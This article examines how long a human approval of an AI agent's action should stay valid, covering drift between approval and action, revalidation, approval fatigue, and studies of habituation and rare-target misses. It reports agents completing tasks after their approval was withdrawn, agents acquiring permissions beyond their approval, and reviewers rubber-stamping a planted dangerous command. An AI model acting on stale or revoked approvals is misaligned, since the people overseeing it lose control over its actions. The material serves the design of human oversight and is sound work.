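# How long a human approval of an AI agent's action should stay valid

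## What is an approval validity window, and why is its length disputed?

An approval validity window is the time during which an AI agent may carry out an action after a person approves it. If a manager approves a payment at noon and the window is one hour, the agent may send the money at 12:40, but at 13:10 it would have to ask again. Engineers disagree about how long the window should be. A long window lets an action run after its circumstances have changed, but a short one can lead to more requests, and people who face many requests may stop reading them.

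An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions as well as producing text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) describes the usual mechanism. A developer gives the model a list of tools, such as a database query, an email function or a payment service. The model writes a structured call that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The surrounding program executes the call and returns the result to the model, which picks the next step. If every call passes through this program, it can also hold a call until a person responds.

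### Which actions wait for a person

Most of an agent's calls don't need a person's approval. The baseline in Amazon's cloud guidance, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, lets an agent read data on its own, requires one reviewer for low-risk changes, and sets stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. UT Austin's lecture slides, *Authorization you build*, sort actions by their consequences and by whether anyone can undo them. In the slides' scheme, reading a code repository is automatic, sending an email needs a person's approval of that exact email, and deleting data needs two people or an emergency procedure. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes such sorting as a sequence in which fixed rules block dangerous actions, further rules allow low-risk ones, and a person decides on the rest.

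An approval is a record that a person said yes to a specific action, or class of actions, that an agent proposed. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from an allowance, which is the controlling software's current permission to proceed. An approval of an insurance claim can stay on file for years, but it doesn't settle whether the payment may go out today. A validity window is one fairly crude way of deciding that.

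### Why the action can come much later

Approval software is often designed to allow for a wait. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the tool's name and the call's parameters as a snapshot, sends a request to the approver and suspends that line of work. The agent can work on other tasks in the meantime. Once the person approves, the system loads the snapshot and resumes where it stopped, with the same parameters. The snapshot preserves what the person approved but not the circumstances in which they approved it.

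More delay can follow the yes:

- The job may join a queue behind other jobs, or wait for a quiet hour.
- The person may have approved a long plan in which the risky step comes near the end.
- The first attempt may fail. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, give the case of a payment request that goes out while the response gets lost, so that the agent cannot tell whether the money moved and may try again later.
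- The action may belong to a scheduled run. As UT Austin points out, an unattended job has no one to ask, so any yes has to come beforehand.

The delay before an approval also matters. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) studies systems in which a language model, rather than a person, approves each adjustment to a running process. It counts an approval's age from the moment the system observed the facts, so the age includes the time spent deciding. The same method suits human approvers, who are usually much slower, so an approval given a second ago can rest on information from last week.

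### One deletion, three possible times

Suppose an agent is cleaning up a company's customer database. It finds 400 customers who have not signed in for two years and proposes to delete their records. At 10:00 an engineer looks at the list and approves the deletion. It might then run at 10:02, at 14:00, or the following Monday.

Very little is likely to have changed by 10:02, two minutes after the engineer's approval. One of the 400 customers could have signed in during that time, but a more realistic worry is that the list was already out of date when the engineer saw it. If the agent compiled it at 08:30, it was an hour and a half old by then.

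By 14:00 a few customers may have come back, perhaps because marketing sent a reminder that morning. The legal department may have asked everyone to keep the records of a customer who is suing the company. The engineer may have learned that last night's backup failed, so the deletion would be permanent.

By Monday, these changes have had more time to happen, and slower ones may have happened too. The company may have adopted a new rule on how long it keeps customer data. The engineer may have moved to another team and no longer have the authority to approve deletions. What Monday's run deletes also depends on what exactly the engineer approved. If the approval covered 400 named records, the run deletes those 400, including any that have become active again. If it covered "inactive customers", the agent may repeat its search on Monday and find 430, including people whose names the engineer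 never saw. For this reason, the UT Austin slides tie an approval to one exact effect in one exact state, and never to a goal.

Drift is any change after the approval that would alter a careful person's answer. A new postal address for one of the 400 customers is not drift, because the engineer would still say yes. An approval is stale when drift has removed its justification and the system accepts it anyway. This happens in what computer security has long called the time-of-check to time-of-use gap, the interval between verifying that an action is acceptable and carrying it out. *Time-of-Check Time-of-Use Attacks Against LLMs* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reproduces an abstract that applies the term to cases where an agent validates a file or a service's response and somebody modifies it before the agent uses it. In the customer records example, ordinary business can cause drift without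 an attack.

A system can respond to the gap in two basic ways. In re-approval, it asks the person again because the earlier approval has lapsed. In revalidation, it automatically checks that the approval's conditions still hold just before the action runs. On Monday, revalidation might compare each of the 400 records with its state at 10:00 on the day of the approval and contact the engineer only if something differs.

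### Three durations and three clocks

People who discuss how long an approval "lasts" may have any of three durations in mind.

| Duration | Clock starts when | Clock runs out when | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending period | the agent sends the request | the request lapses for want of an answer | a request sent at 09:40 lapses at 17:00 |
| Validity window | the person approves | the action may no longer run on that approval | the yes of 10:00 covers a run until 11:00 |
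| Life of a standing grant | the person approves | the grant expires or somebody withdraws it | the agent may delete inactive records every Monday until the end of the year |

The pending period is the one developers most visibly set. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, documentation from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, includes a sample program that gives an expense claim a timeout of seven days, and the same mechanism can hold a request for months or longer. The timeout limits how long the claim waits for an answer, not how long an approval stays valid. Once someone approves the claim, the program immediately moves on to processing it. The program validates the expense only before the wait, so it can process a claim using a check that is nearly a week old. Even a very short validity window would not prevent this, because almost no time passes between the approval and the action.

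*Right to History* (2026) describes a control layer for agents that handles the wait differently. It treats an unanswered request as a refusal once the timeout passes. If a human approves the request, the system resubmits the action and checks the agent's status and permissions again, since these may have changed during the wait.

Two proposals use a fifteen-minute validity window in their examples but start it at different points. In the UT Austin lecture code, the window begins when the program creates the approval record. In *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a draft internet specification, the approver signs a record that already contains its issue and expiry times. In the draft's example, the issue time is 17:21:05, one second after the request, and the expiry time is 17:36:05. An approver who signs at 17:30 therefore leaves the agent about six minutes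 to act. Starting the window early has the advantage of also limiting the age of the information behind the approval, but it penalises approvers who read slowly and carefully.

A standing grant is an approval that covers repeated actions, whether for a session, for a project or without limit. In the software that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys, options range from approving a single action to "always allow". AWS uses the term persistent trust grants and advises developers to tie each one to a specific command, parameter pattern or resource.

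### Single-use and reusable approvals

A validity window limits when an approval can be used, and a separate rule limits how many times. A single-use approval permits one execution, while a reusable one, such as a standing grant, permits many. Either kind can have a window of any length. For example, a single-use approval might stay valid for a month, and a reusable one might expire after ten minutes.

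Zhang and colleagues show how software can enforce single use. Their system gives each approval an identifier and marks it as used just before the first step that could have an effect. A second process or a retry then cannot use the same approval. The approval stays used even if the program crashes immediately after claiming it. This prevents an agent from paying an invoice twice on one approval, but a failed attempt may need a new approval even though the window is still open. A longer window would not remove that extra request, because it comes from the single-use rule.

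### When a shorter window means more requests

It is tempting to assume that halving the window doubles the number of requests. Usually it does nothing of the kind.

A single-use approval needs to be requested again only if the delay between approval and execution is longer than the validity window. If the action runs immediately, the window's length doesn't affect the number of requests. In the customer records example, approval came at 10:00. A run at 10:02 needs no second request if the window is longer than two minutes, while a run at 14:00 needs one if the window is shorter than four hours. A run on Monday needs one if the window closes before then.

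Each action delayed past the validity window requires one additional approval request. Suppose an agent obtains 100 single-use approvals in a month, of which 90 lead to action within a minute, six wait between one and four hours in a queue, and four wait until the following week. A one-day window adds four requests, and a one-hour window adds ten. A five-minute window also adds ten, because no action has a delay between five minutes and an hour.

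This count assumes that the action runs promptly after the second approval. If each new approval sends the job to the back of a four-hour queue, a one-hour approval will always expire before the job runs, and the engineer will get the same request all day. It is more sensible to ask when the job reaches the front of the queue, which can also avoid the extra request. The engineer whose deletion is due at 14:00 could get a single request at 13:55 instead of one at 10:00 and another at 14:00. That works only if somebody is there to answer, which is doubtful for a job due at 03:00 on a Monday.

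Reusable approvals follow a different rule, because each use after the grant has expired needs a new grant. Let the agent clean the database every Monday for a year, 52 runs in all:

- A grant for the whole year takes one request.
- A grant that covers 13 runs takes four requests over the year.
- A grant that lasts less than a week takes 52, one for each run.

Shortening the window below one week doesn't increase the number of requests further. A one-day window and a one-hour window both mean 52 requests, provided each run promptly follows its approval. A short window therefore adds requests when an agent uses an approval often, but makes no difference when it uses the approval only once.

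### The case for fresh approvals and the case for fewer

Those who want fresh approvals argue that circumstances can change after an approval is given. Bhadane and colleagues imagine an agent that is allowed to settle insurance claims below $5,000 without a senior reviewer. It approves a $4,800 claim, but a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200 before the payment goes out. The approval was correct when the agent gave it but no longer covers the claim. Surapani and colleagues call the general process "authorization decay". The UT Austin slides list the belief that an approval "stays valid until it is used" as a common misunderstanding.

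Bucci, Caballero and Karp take the argument furthest in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, where they hold that authority must end when its justification ends, regardless of the grant's expiry date. They consider a time limit a useful practical control because it limits how long an agent can use a stale grant, but not a substitute for checking whether the grant is still justified. They also note that a person who loses authority halfway through a task stops, while an agent with no way to escalate the matter carries on.

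The argument for longer windows is that reviewers have limited attention. An approval request protects the customer records only if the engineer evaluates it. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as a person answers more requests, and it can end in rubber-stamping, which is approving requests without evaluating them. AWS warns that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamping. Attackers can also exploit the habit of approving requests through push-bombing, in which they send a person repeated login approval requests until the person accepts one. On this view, one carefully considered approval may be worth more than fifty hasty ones, since the person does the thinking once, when setting the limits.

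The two camps' positions are compatible. Surapani and colleagues mention both dangers in the same sentence, and Bucci and colleagues, who insist on current authority, also list reviewer fatigue as a way control fails. Both groups describe how people who get too many requests grant broad permissions to make the requests stop. A policy of very short windows could therefore lead the engineer to choose "always allow", which would give the agent a longer-lived approval than anyone had proposed.

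The disagreement is therefore largely about how often drift occurs between the approval and the action, what share of the requests that should be refused the reviewer does refuse (the detection rate), and how much each added request lowers that rate. If the engineer gets the deletion request again on Monday, sees the same sentence about 400 inactive customers and approves it from habit, the approval is more recent but gives the company no additional protection. The second request saves twelve accounts if the engineer notices that those customers signed in over the weekend.

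## What can change between an approval and the action?

At least five things can change between an approval and the action. The target of the action may change, or the facts around it may. The person may no longer want the action, or the task may already be finished. The agent itself may also have changed. These changes overlap in practice, but it helps to separate them because a check that detects one kind often misses another.

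### Five kinds of drift

The simplest change is to the thing the action works on. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes seventeen security flaws, all now fixed, in three agent products where an action went beyond its approval. In two of these cases, the approved text stayed the same but what it referred to changed. In one, a user approved a command that runs a script, somebody rewrote the script, and the agent software ran the new contents on the old approval. In the other, the user approved a working directory that was really a link to a folder, and the link later pointed to a different folder.

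Only five of the seventeen flaws involved a change after the approval. In the other twelve, the approval never covered what the software did, for example because the screen left out some of a command's arguments. Even a one-second window would not have prevented those. The counts include only reported flaws, so they don't show how common either problem is in everyday use.

On a web page, the target can change within seconds. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement loads over the spot an agent has decided to click, so the click opens the advertisement. The researchers tested ten open-source browser agents on nine constructed cases and five real websites, and every agent failed on at least one type of change. Agents that click at screen coordinates did badly when the layout moved, but agents that select a button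 by its identifier in the page's code often coped, because their click either reaches the intended button or fails.

An identifier doesn't help if the button stays the same but the surrounding facts change. In another constructed case, the agent is told to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The price is $500 when the agent decides and $700 when it presses the button. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar case in an office, where an application approves marking invoice 4711 as paid, but the vendor is added to a blocklist before the update runs. The invoice and the command haven't changed, but a careful person would now refuse the update.

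The person's wishes can change while everything else stays the same. Santos-Grueiro imagines an agent that is about to release a new version of some software when the owner revokes the only approval. The software and its destination have not changed, so a check that compares versions passes and the release goes ahead.

Santos-Grueiro also tested how agents respond to such changes. Five language models worked through 18 tasks in which the owner withdrew the approval, or changed something it depended on, after the work had begun. Each model had instructions to act only while the approval and its conditions still held. Without a notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authority in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. With a notice, the counts fell to one and zero respectively. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, only improved from 26 to 15, mainly because it often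 sent the final change before the notice could arrive. The larger models mostly obeyed a withdrawal once they knew about it, but they were poor at finding out for themselves. In 14 of the 36 runs without a notice, the agent could have discovered the change with its ordinary tools, but GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in eight of them.

Revoking an approval may not stop the action. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that a long task can leave behind queued jobs, scheduled jobs and credentials that the agent has passed to other programs. Some of these can still cause actions after the person presses "cancel". People also sometimes change their minds without telling anyone. No automatic check can detect that, which is probably the best argument for asking the person again.

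An approval can also remain valid after it has served its purpose. For example, an approval for a payment might still allow a retry after the payment has gone through. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a less obvious case, in which a coding agent must copy a new timeout setting from one file to another. The agent gets temporary access to the second file, which should end when that part of the job ends. If the system leaves the access open, the agent keeps a permission it no longer needs.

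Finally, the agent itself may have changed since the person approved it. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent that a user has authorised to find out why a test fails. Later in the session, the agent might save untrusted text as a rule for future work, replace a local test with one that uses the network, or hand the next phase to a second agent that publishes software. The permission is still in force, but the user evaluated only the earlier version. In a simpler example from Surapani and colleagues, an agent approved to read a calendar later gains access to email or payments without anyone deploying new code.

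Zhang and Zhang list six classes of change that can make a grant stale:

- the agent's model, instructions or memory
- its tools and credentials
- the other agents it delegates to
- the phase of the task
- outside content that starts to steer its behaviour
- the safeguards around it

A change in the phase of the task is easy to overlook. When an agent moves from testing code to publishing it, the consequences become much more serious, even if its model and tools stay the same. Zhang and Zhang propose that each grant should state in advance which changes leave it valid, so that not every change triggers a new request. Their paper presents a formal model and does not measure how often these changes happen.

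### Authorization decay

Surapani and colleagues use "authorization decay" to describe how valid authority becomes stale, excessive or ambiguous as the work goes on. They note that a call that was fine as the first step of a task may not be fine as the fiftieth. Their examples of decay include a finished task, new instructions from the user and a document that has become more sensitive.

An expiry time doesn't prevent this. Software usually carries permission in a token, a digital credential that a program presents to a service. The issuer sets the expiry time when creating the token, and the service compares that time with the clock when the program presents it. Suppose the engineer in the customer records example gives the agent a token that lasts until 18:00. At 11:30 the legal department asks everyone to keep one customer's records. At 14:00 the token is still valid, so the service accepts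 the deletion. The expiry check worked correctly, but it couldn't account for the 11:30 request.

A token can also expire halfway through a job while the reasons for the approval still hold. The person then has to answer another request, which adds no protection.

One remedy is to tie each authorization to the agent's current authority as well as to time. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), each authorization carries a number that identifies the state of the agent's authority when the system issued it. If that number is out of date, the system refuses the action, even if the authorization has not expired. The number need not advance after a change that leaves the agent's effective permissions the same.

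A check that a plan is current can itself go out of date. This happened in AWS's October 2025 outage, which involved conventional automation and no AI agent. A program checked that its plan for updating internet addresses was newer than the last one applied, but then ran unusually slowly. By the time it applied its plan, a second program had applied a newer one, and the old plan overwrote it. AWS writes that the check "was stale by this time". A usually harmless gap between a check and an action can become dangerous when something delays the action.

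### Counting the opportunities for drift

These cases show that drift happens, but not how often. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, counted the opportunities for it. They define the time-of-check to time-of-use gap more narrowly, as the time between an agent's step that reads some state and its later step that relies on that state. This gap doesn't involve human approval. They call a task vulnerable if something else could change the state between those steps.

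Lilienthal and Hong started from AgentDojo, a test suite of 97 tasks in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office environments. They removed the tasks designed as attacks and those that needed fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They checked the correct sequence of calls for each remaining task by hand and judged that 56 of the 66 contained a step that relied on information read earlier.

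They tried three defences:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor for risky pairs of tool calls caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions, and only 14% of those in the agent's own plans.
- Fusing two calls into a single operation reduced the average gap in the Slack tasks from 1.7 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

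With all three in place, the share of runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the gap shrank from about 1.8 seconds to 0.08 seconds. The shorter gap is the clearer result, since the fall from 12% to 8% amounts to only about three runs across 66 tasks. The paper also doesn't reconcile the 12% with the 55 vulnerable plans out of 66. All these figures describe places where a change could do harm, and none of them estimates how often something does change.

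### Measuring how often the verdict changes

Shraga and colleagues come closer to measuring drift itself. They used five simulators of systems that adjust themselves while running. In each, a controller proposed actions and a fixed rule determined whether each action was acceptable in the current state. In the sensor network, for example, the rule allowed at most 10% packet loss. The researchers then applied the same rule to the same action in a later state from the recording. They tested several gaps between one and ten steps, and compared the systems at eight steps.

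After eight steps, 5.3% to 48.4% of all verdicts had changed. Of the actions initially judged acceptable, 3.4% to 24.7% were no longer acceptable.

| Simulated system | What it adjusts | Changed verdicts as the delay grows | Acceptable actions that had become unacceptable after eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaIoT | communication settings in a sensor network | near 48% after one step, then almost level | 24.0% |
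| SimTune | settings of a simulator for cloud resources | near 48% after one step, then almost level | 24.7% |
| mRUBiS | repairs to an online marketplace | up from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight | 13.8% |
| SWITCH | choice of image-recognition model | roughly flat | 6.8% |
| SimDex | assignment of jobs to servers | low, with small variations | 3.4% |

The share of changed verdicts differs from the expiry rate for two reasons. It counts changes in both directions, so it includes actions that were unacceptable at first and became acceptable later. It also divides by all proposed actions, while the expiry rate divides only by those that were acceptable at the start.

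Suppose a controller proposes 100 actions, of which 60 are acceptable. Eight steps later, 12 of those 60 have become unacceptable and 18 of the other 40 have become acceptable. The verdict has changed for 30% of the actions, but only 20% of the approvals (12 of 60) have expired. The expiry rate can also be higher than the rate of changed verdicts. If only 10 of the 100 actions are acceptable, and five of those become unacceptable while nothing else changes, then 5% of verdicts have changed and 50% of approvals have expired.

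The expiry rate is the rate that matters for a validity window, because an approved action that becomes unacceptable can do damage, while a refused action that becomes acceptable is a missed opportunity. Subtracting one published range from the other doesn't give the number of missed opportunities, because the two measures come from separate sets of recorded runs.

These were machine verdicts in simulators, not human approvals. Each system's rule checked one main quantity, such as packet loss, and the paper doesn't present it as a complete test of safety. Four language models also acted as approvers in DeltaIoT. After eight steps, 11.5% to 36.8% of the actions each model had approved were unacceptable, but this includes actions the model should have refused in the first place.

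The study's timescale is also much shorter than that of human approval. Steps differ in length across the simulators, but in the paper's example a step lasts a quarter of a second, so eight steps take two seconds. At that rate, a manager who answers after a minute is 240 steps late, far beyond the ten that the study covered. The 24.7% figure is therefore not the share of human approvals that go stale.

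### Why age is a poor guide to drift

A fixed window makes sense if older approvals are reliably more dangerous than newer ones. Only mRUBiS clearly showed this pattern, and its rise was uneven. In DeltaIoT and SimTune, cutting the delay from eight steps to one would hardly have affected the share of changed verdicts. Shraga and colleagues suggest that conditions in these two systems may cross the line between acceptable and unacceptable very often, though the curves can't confirm this. In SWITCH and SimDex, waiting longer added little to the share of changed verdicts. The curves include changes in both directions, and the paper reports the expiry rate only at eight steps, so how the expiry rate varies with an approval's age is still unmeasured.

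Similar evidence comes from experiments with agents that operate a screen. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) asked a model to click on a moving balloon. At higher speeds, it always missed when the click went to the balloon's original position and always hit when the software updated the position just before clicking. The model took equally long in both conditions. In another task, an agent had to click a notification before it disappeared. Two runs failed, each with a 400-millisecond delay between screenshot and click. In one, the notification disappeared after the agent had committed to the click. In the other, it had already disappeared, but the agent's latest screenshot still showed it. A faster click might have prevented the first failure, but the second run needed a newer screenshot.

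The right window therefore depends on the action. Among the 400 inactive customers, one may be a firm that closed years ago, and an approval to delete its record could stay sound for months. Another may have passed the two-year limit only yesterday and could sign in again within the hour if marketing sends a reminder. A one-day window is needlessly short for the first customer and too long for the second. The two records differ in how close they are to the point where the engineer would refuse the deletion, and in how quickly they could reach it. Shraga and colleagues propose the Freshness-Bounded Shield, which uses estimates of these two quantities to give each approval its own lifetime.

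## How does repeated asking affect the people who approve?

A re-approval protects against drift only if the person notices what has changed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the most direct evidence on how well people notice problems, a trial in which only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused a clearly dangerous command. About 17% refused it early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more requests.

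### The planted command

Anthropic makes Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software for developers. It hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study and gave them a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed.

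Anthropic compared the testers with an automated classifier, which checks each action an agent proposes and blocks those it rates too risky. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and did as well late in a session as early. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that they refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
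| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little as a second check behind the classifier. They refused six of the 116 commands it allowed, about 5%, so the two together would have caught 943 commands instead of the classifier's 937.

The fall in the detection rate from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses. About 83% of the testers who met the dangerous command early in a session approved it, so testers would still have approved most dangerous commands even if fewer requests had kept the detection rate at its early level.

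### How far the result carries over

The testers were not working on their own code, so a destructive command could not damage anything they cared about. People seem to adjust their care to the setting. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, and 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. An engineer responsible for a live customer database might therefore do better than 13.6%. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

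Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result could mean that everyone catches about one in seven, or that one person in seven catches nearly all of them and the rest catch none. In the second case, a company could send its risky requests to the few reliable reviewers.

The figures for early and late in a session come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group, or whether it chose the timing at random. If people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 requests, some of the fall reflects who was still answering by then.

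Anthropic has an interest in the comparison, since it sells the product that contains the classifier and published the results when it made the classifier the default. The 89% is also hard to judge because Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the trial, and a program that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant confirmation requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He asks for "more independent confirmation", mainly of Anthropic's separate tests against hidden malicious instructions.

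Anthropic varied the number of earlier requests but not the age of an approval, which is the trial's main limitation for setting validity windows. No tester saw the same action again after their approval of it had lapsed. People might judge a re-approval better because they already know the case, or worse because they remember saying yes. The trial can't settle this, but it does suggest that people review less well when they get extra requests.

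### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

In everyday use of Claude Code, people reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of plans, which describe the work the agent proposes to do. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it concedes that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that a reviewer is inattentive, because an attentive reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Suppose an engineer gets 1,000 requests and ought to refuse 30 of them. If she reads carefully and refuses exactly those 30, she approves 97% of the requests and catches every bad one. A colleague who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but on average he catches only about one of the 30 bad ones, or 3%.

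Somebody has to know which requests were bad to tell the two apart, so a planted command is more informative than any amount of usage data, even in an artificial setting.

A plan contains many choices, and a user can reject a safe plan because they would rather solve the problem differently. The 39% rejection rate shows that users are willing to reject a plan when they object to something in it. It doesn't show that they would catch 39% of dangerous plans, or that they would catch more dangerous actions by reviewing plans instead of commands.

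### What practitioners say about their own attention

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but eventually "stopped caring" after the agent kept asking for similar things. Another found it exhausting to check what each request was for, and a third complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

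Deadlines were also a cause, according to some interviewees. One described having three hours to deliver some work and reading none of it. A longer validity window would do little to help that person, who might well approve even a single request without reading it.

Of the practitioners surveyed, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. A re-approval request is rarely unexpected, since the person has already approved the same action, so it may not get the closer look that an unexpected request would.

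These are self-reports from people the researchers recruited through professional contacts, online forums and social media. Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share who have become less careful is more than a third. The survey is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's trial, in which 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command. If nearly half of users read requests carefully, one would expect more refusals. The samples and settings differ, but some people who believe they read requests carefully probably don't.

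The same doubt applies to software that learns from its users' answers. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure rather than a preference. An agent that stops asking after fifty approvals in a row could be treating inattention as standing permission.

### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a repeated signal. The usual explanation is that the brain stores a model of what it has seen and compares later sights with it. If they match, the person automatically pays less attention. Habituation can start almost immediately. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, a brain-imaging study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, found a large drop in activity in the visual processing centres the second time people saw a security warning, and further drops after that.

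Two experiments published in 2018 followed the effect over a longer period. In the first, reported in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people for about half an hour on each of five consecutive days and tracked their eye movements. Each day they saw 260 images, including 40 different security warnings shown four times each. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the others changed in appearance, for example by turning red or zooming in. The researchers mixed in new images every day to separate habituation from tiredness, since a tired person should respond less to new images too.

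Attention fell within each day and across the week. On average, people's eyes came to rest on an image 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline. It fell more slowly for warnings that changed in appearance.

People who look less at a warning may still heed it, so Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week field experiment. Every weekday, students downloaded and ranked three phone apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card, and had tested them on these four.

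The 102 students in the analysis saw 7,248 warnings, of which 2,695 contained a forbidden permission. They refused 87% of the risky apps at the start and 64% by the end. The rate fell to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, but only to 76% among those whose warnings varied.

In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning lowered the odds of a refusal by about 2.7% if the warnings all looked the same, and by about 1.2% if their design varied. These reductions compound, so someone who began by refusing 87% of risky apps would refuse roughly 63% after 50 identical-looking warnings, or 79% after 50 varied ones.

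The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, far fewer than many users of coding agents see, so attention can fall even when requests are infrequent. More than a third of the warnings were risky, so a lack of risky warnings can't explain the decline either.

Habituation may not explain all of it. The apps were safe, so a student who ignored a warning saw no harm and may have concluded that the rule didn't matter. Afterwards the students still rated the forbidden permissions as far more worrying than the others, at 6.0 against 2.0 on a seven-point scale. They still knew what was risky but may have stopped expecting consequences. People who approve an agent's actions could learn the same lesson, since most of their hasty approvals will also turn out fine.

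Of the older studies that Vance and colleagues review, one by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) is the closest to re-approval. It showed people the same message repeatedly in quick succession and then changed its contents. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up a year later, showing the message more often cut the share who noticed to about a third. A re-approval request that lists 430 customers instead of the previous 400 is the same kind of change. The experiment repeated the message much faster than any sensible approval system would, so 14% is probably too low for a request that comes back after a week.

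The overnight recovery suggests that the spacing of requests matters as well as their number. Twenty requests over a month should do less damage than twenty in an hour. Push-bombing attacks exploit this by sending many login requests in quick succession.

### The prevalence effect

People are also more likely to miss a problem when problems are rare, even if the requests don't look alike. Most evidence for this prevalence effect comes from visual search. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for a target in crowded images that resembled baggage X-rays. In 2007 Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asking people to find a tool among photographs of everyday objects.

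Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists at work. Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal caseload of 14 hospital radiologists, where about 1% of cases were positive. The group missed 30% of the cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 images in one sitting, where half were positive, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers in the later session, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

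| Task | Misses when targets were common | Misses when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Search of crowded images (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner) | 7% (targets in 50% of images) | 30% (in 1%) |
| Search for a tool (Fleck and Mitroff) | 10% (50%) | 31% (2%) |
| The same search, with a key to correct the last answer | 4% (50%) | 10% (2%) |
| Mammograms (Evans and colleagues) | 12% (50%) | 30% (about 1%) |

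The radiologists' two settings differed in more than prevalence, since one was a clinic and the other an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed they were looking at real patients, so this difference should have weakened the result.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) attributes much of the effect to a shift in how much evidence people need before they report a target. When targets are rare, an ambiguous shape is probably harmless, so people demand more evidence, raise fewer false alarms and miss more targets. This is often sensible, because someone who knows that one request in a thousand is bad has good reason to dismiss a vague suspicion. It is a poor policy when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, as when a miss deletes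 a customer database and a false alarm means spending five minutes checking a list.

Fleck and Mitroff blamed haste for the missed targets. When targets were rare, people answered faster, and many realised a moment too late that they had seen one. Half of the 20 participants could press a key to correct their previous answer, and for them rarity had no significant effect on misses. The researchers so doubted that rarity mattered much in radiology, where people spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. The later mammogram results suggest that it does matter there, and that haste isn't the whole explanation.

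Both explanations are plausible for approvals. A reviewer who clicks too quickly might catch the mistake if given a few seconds to cancel. That delay wouldn't help a reviewer who has read the command and judged it harmless because the last 200 were.

How often approvers see each kind of problem may matter more than how often they see problems overall. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An engineer who often refuses deletions because the list is out of date might therefore still miss the one request that breaks a legal hold.

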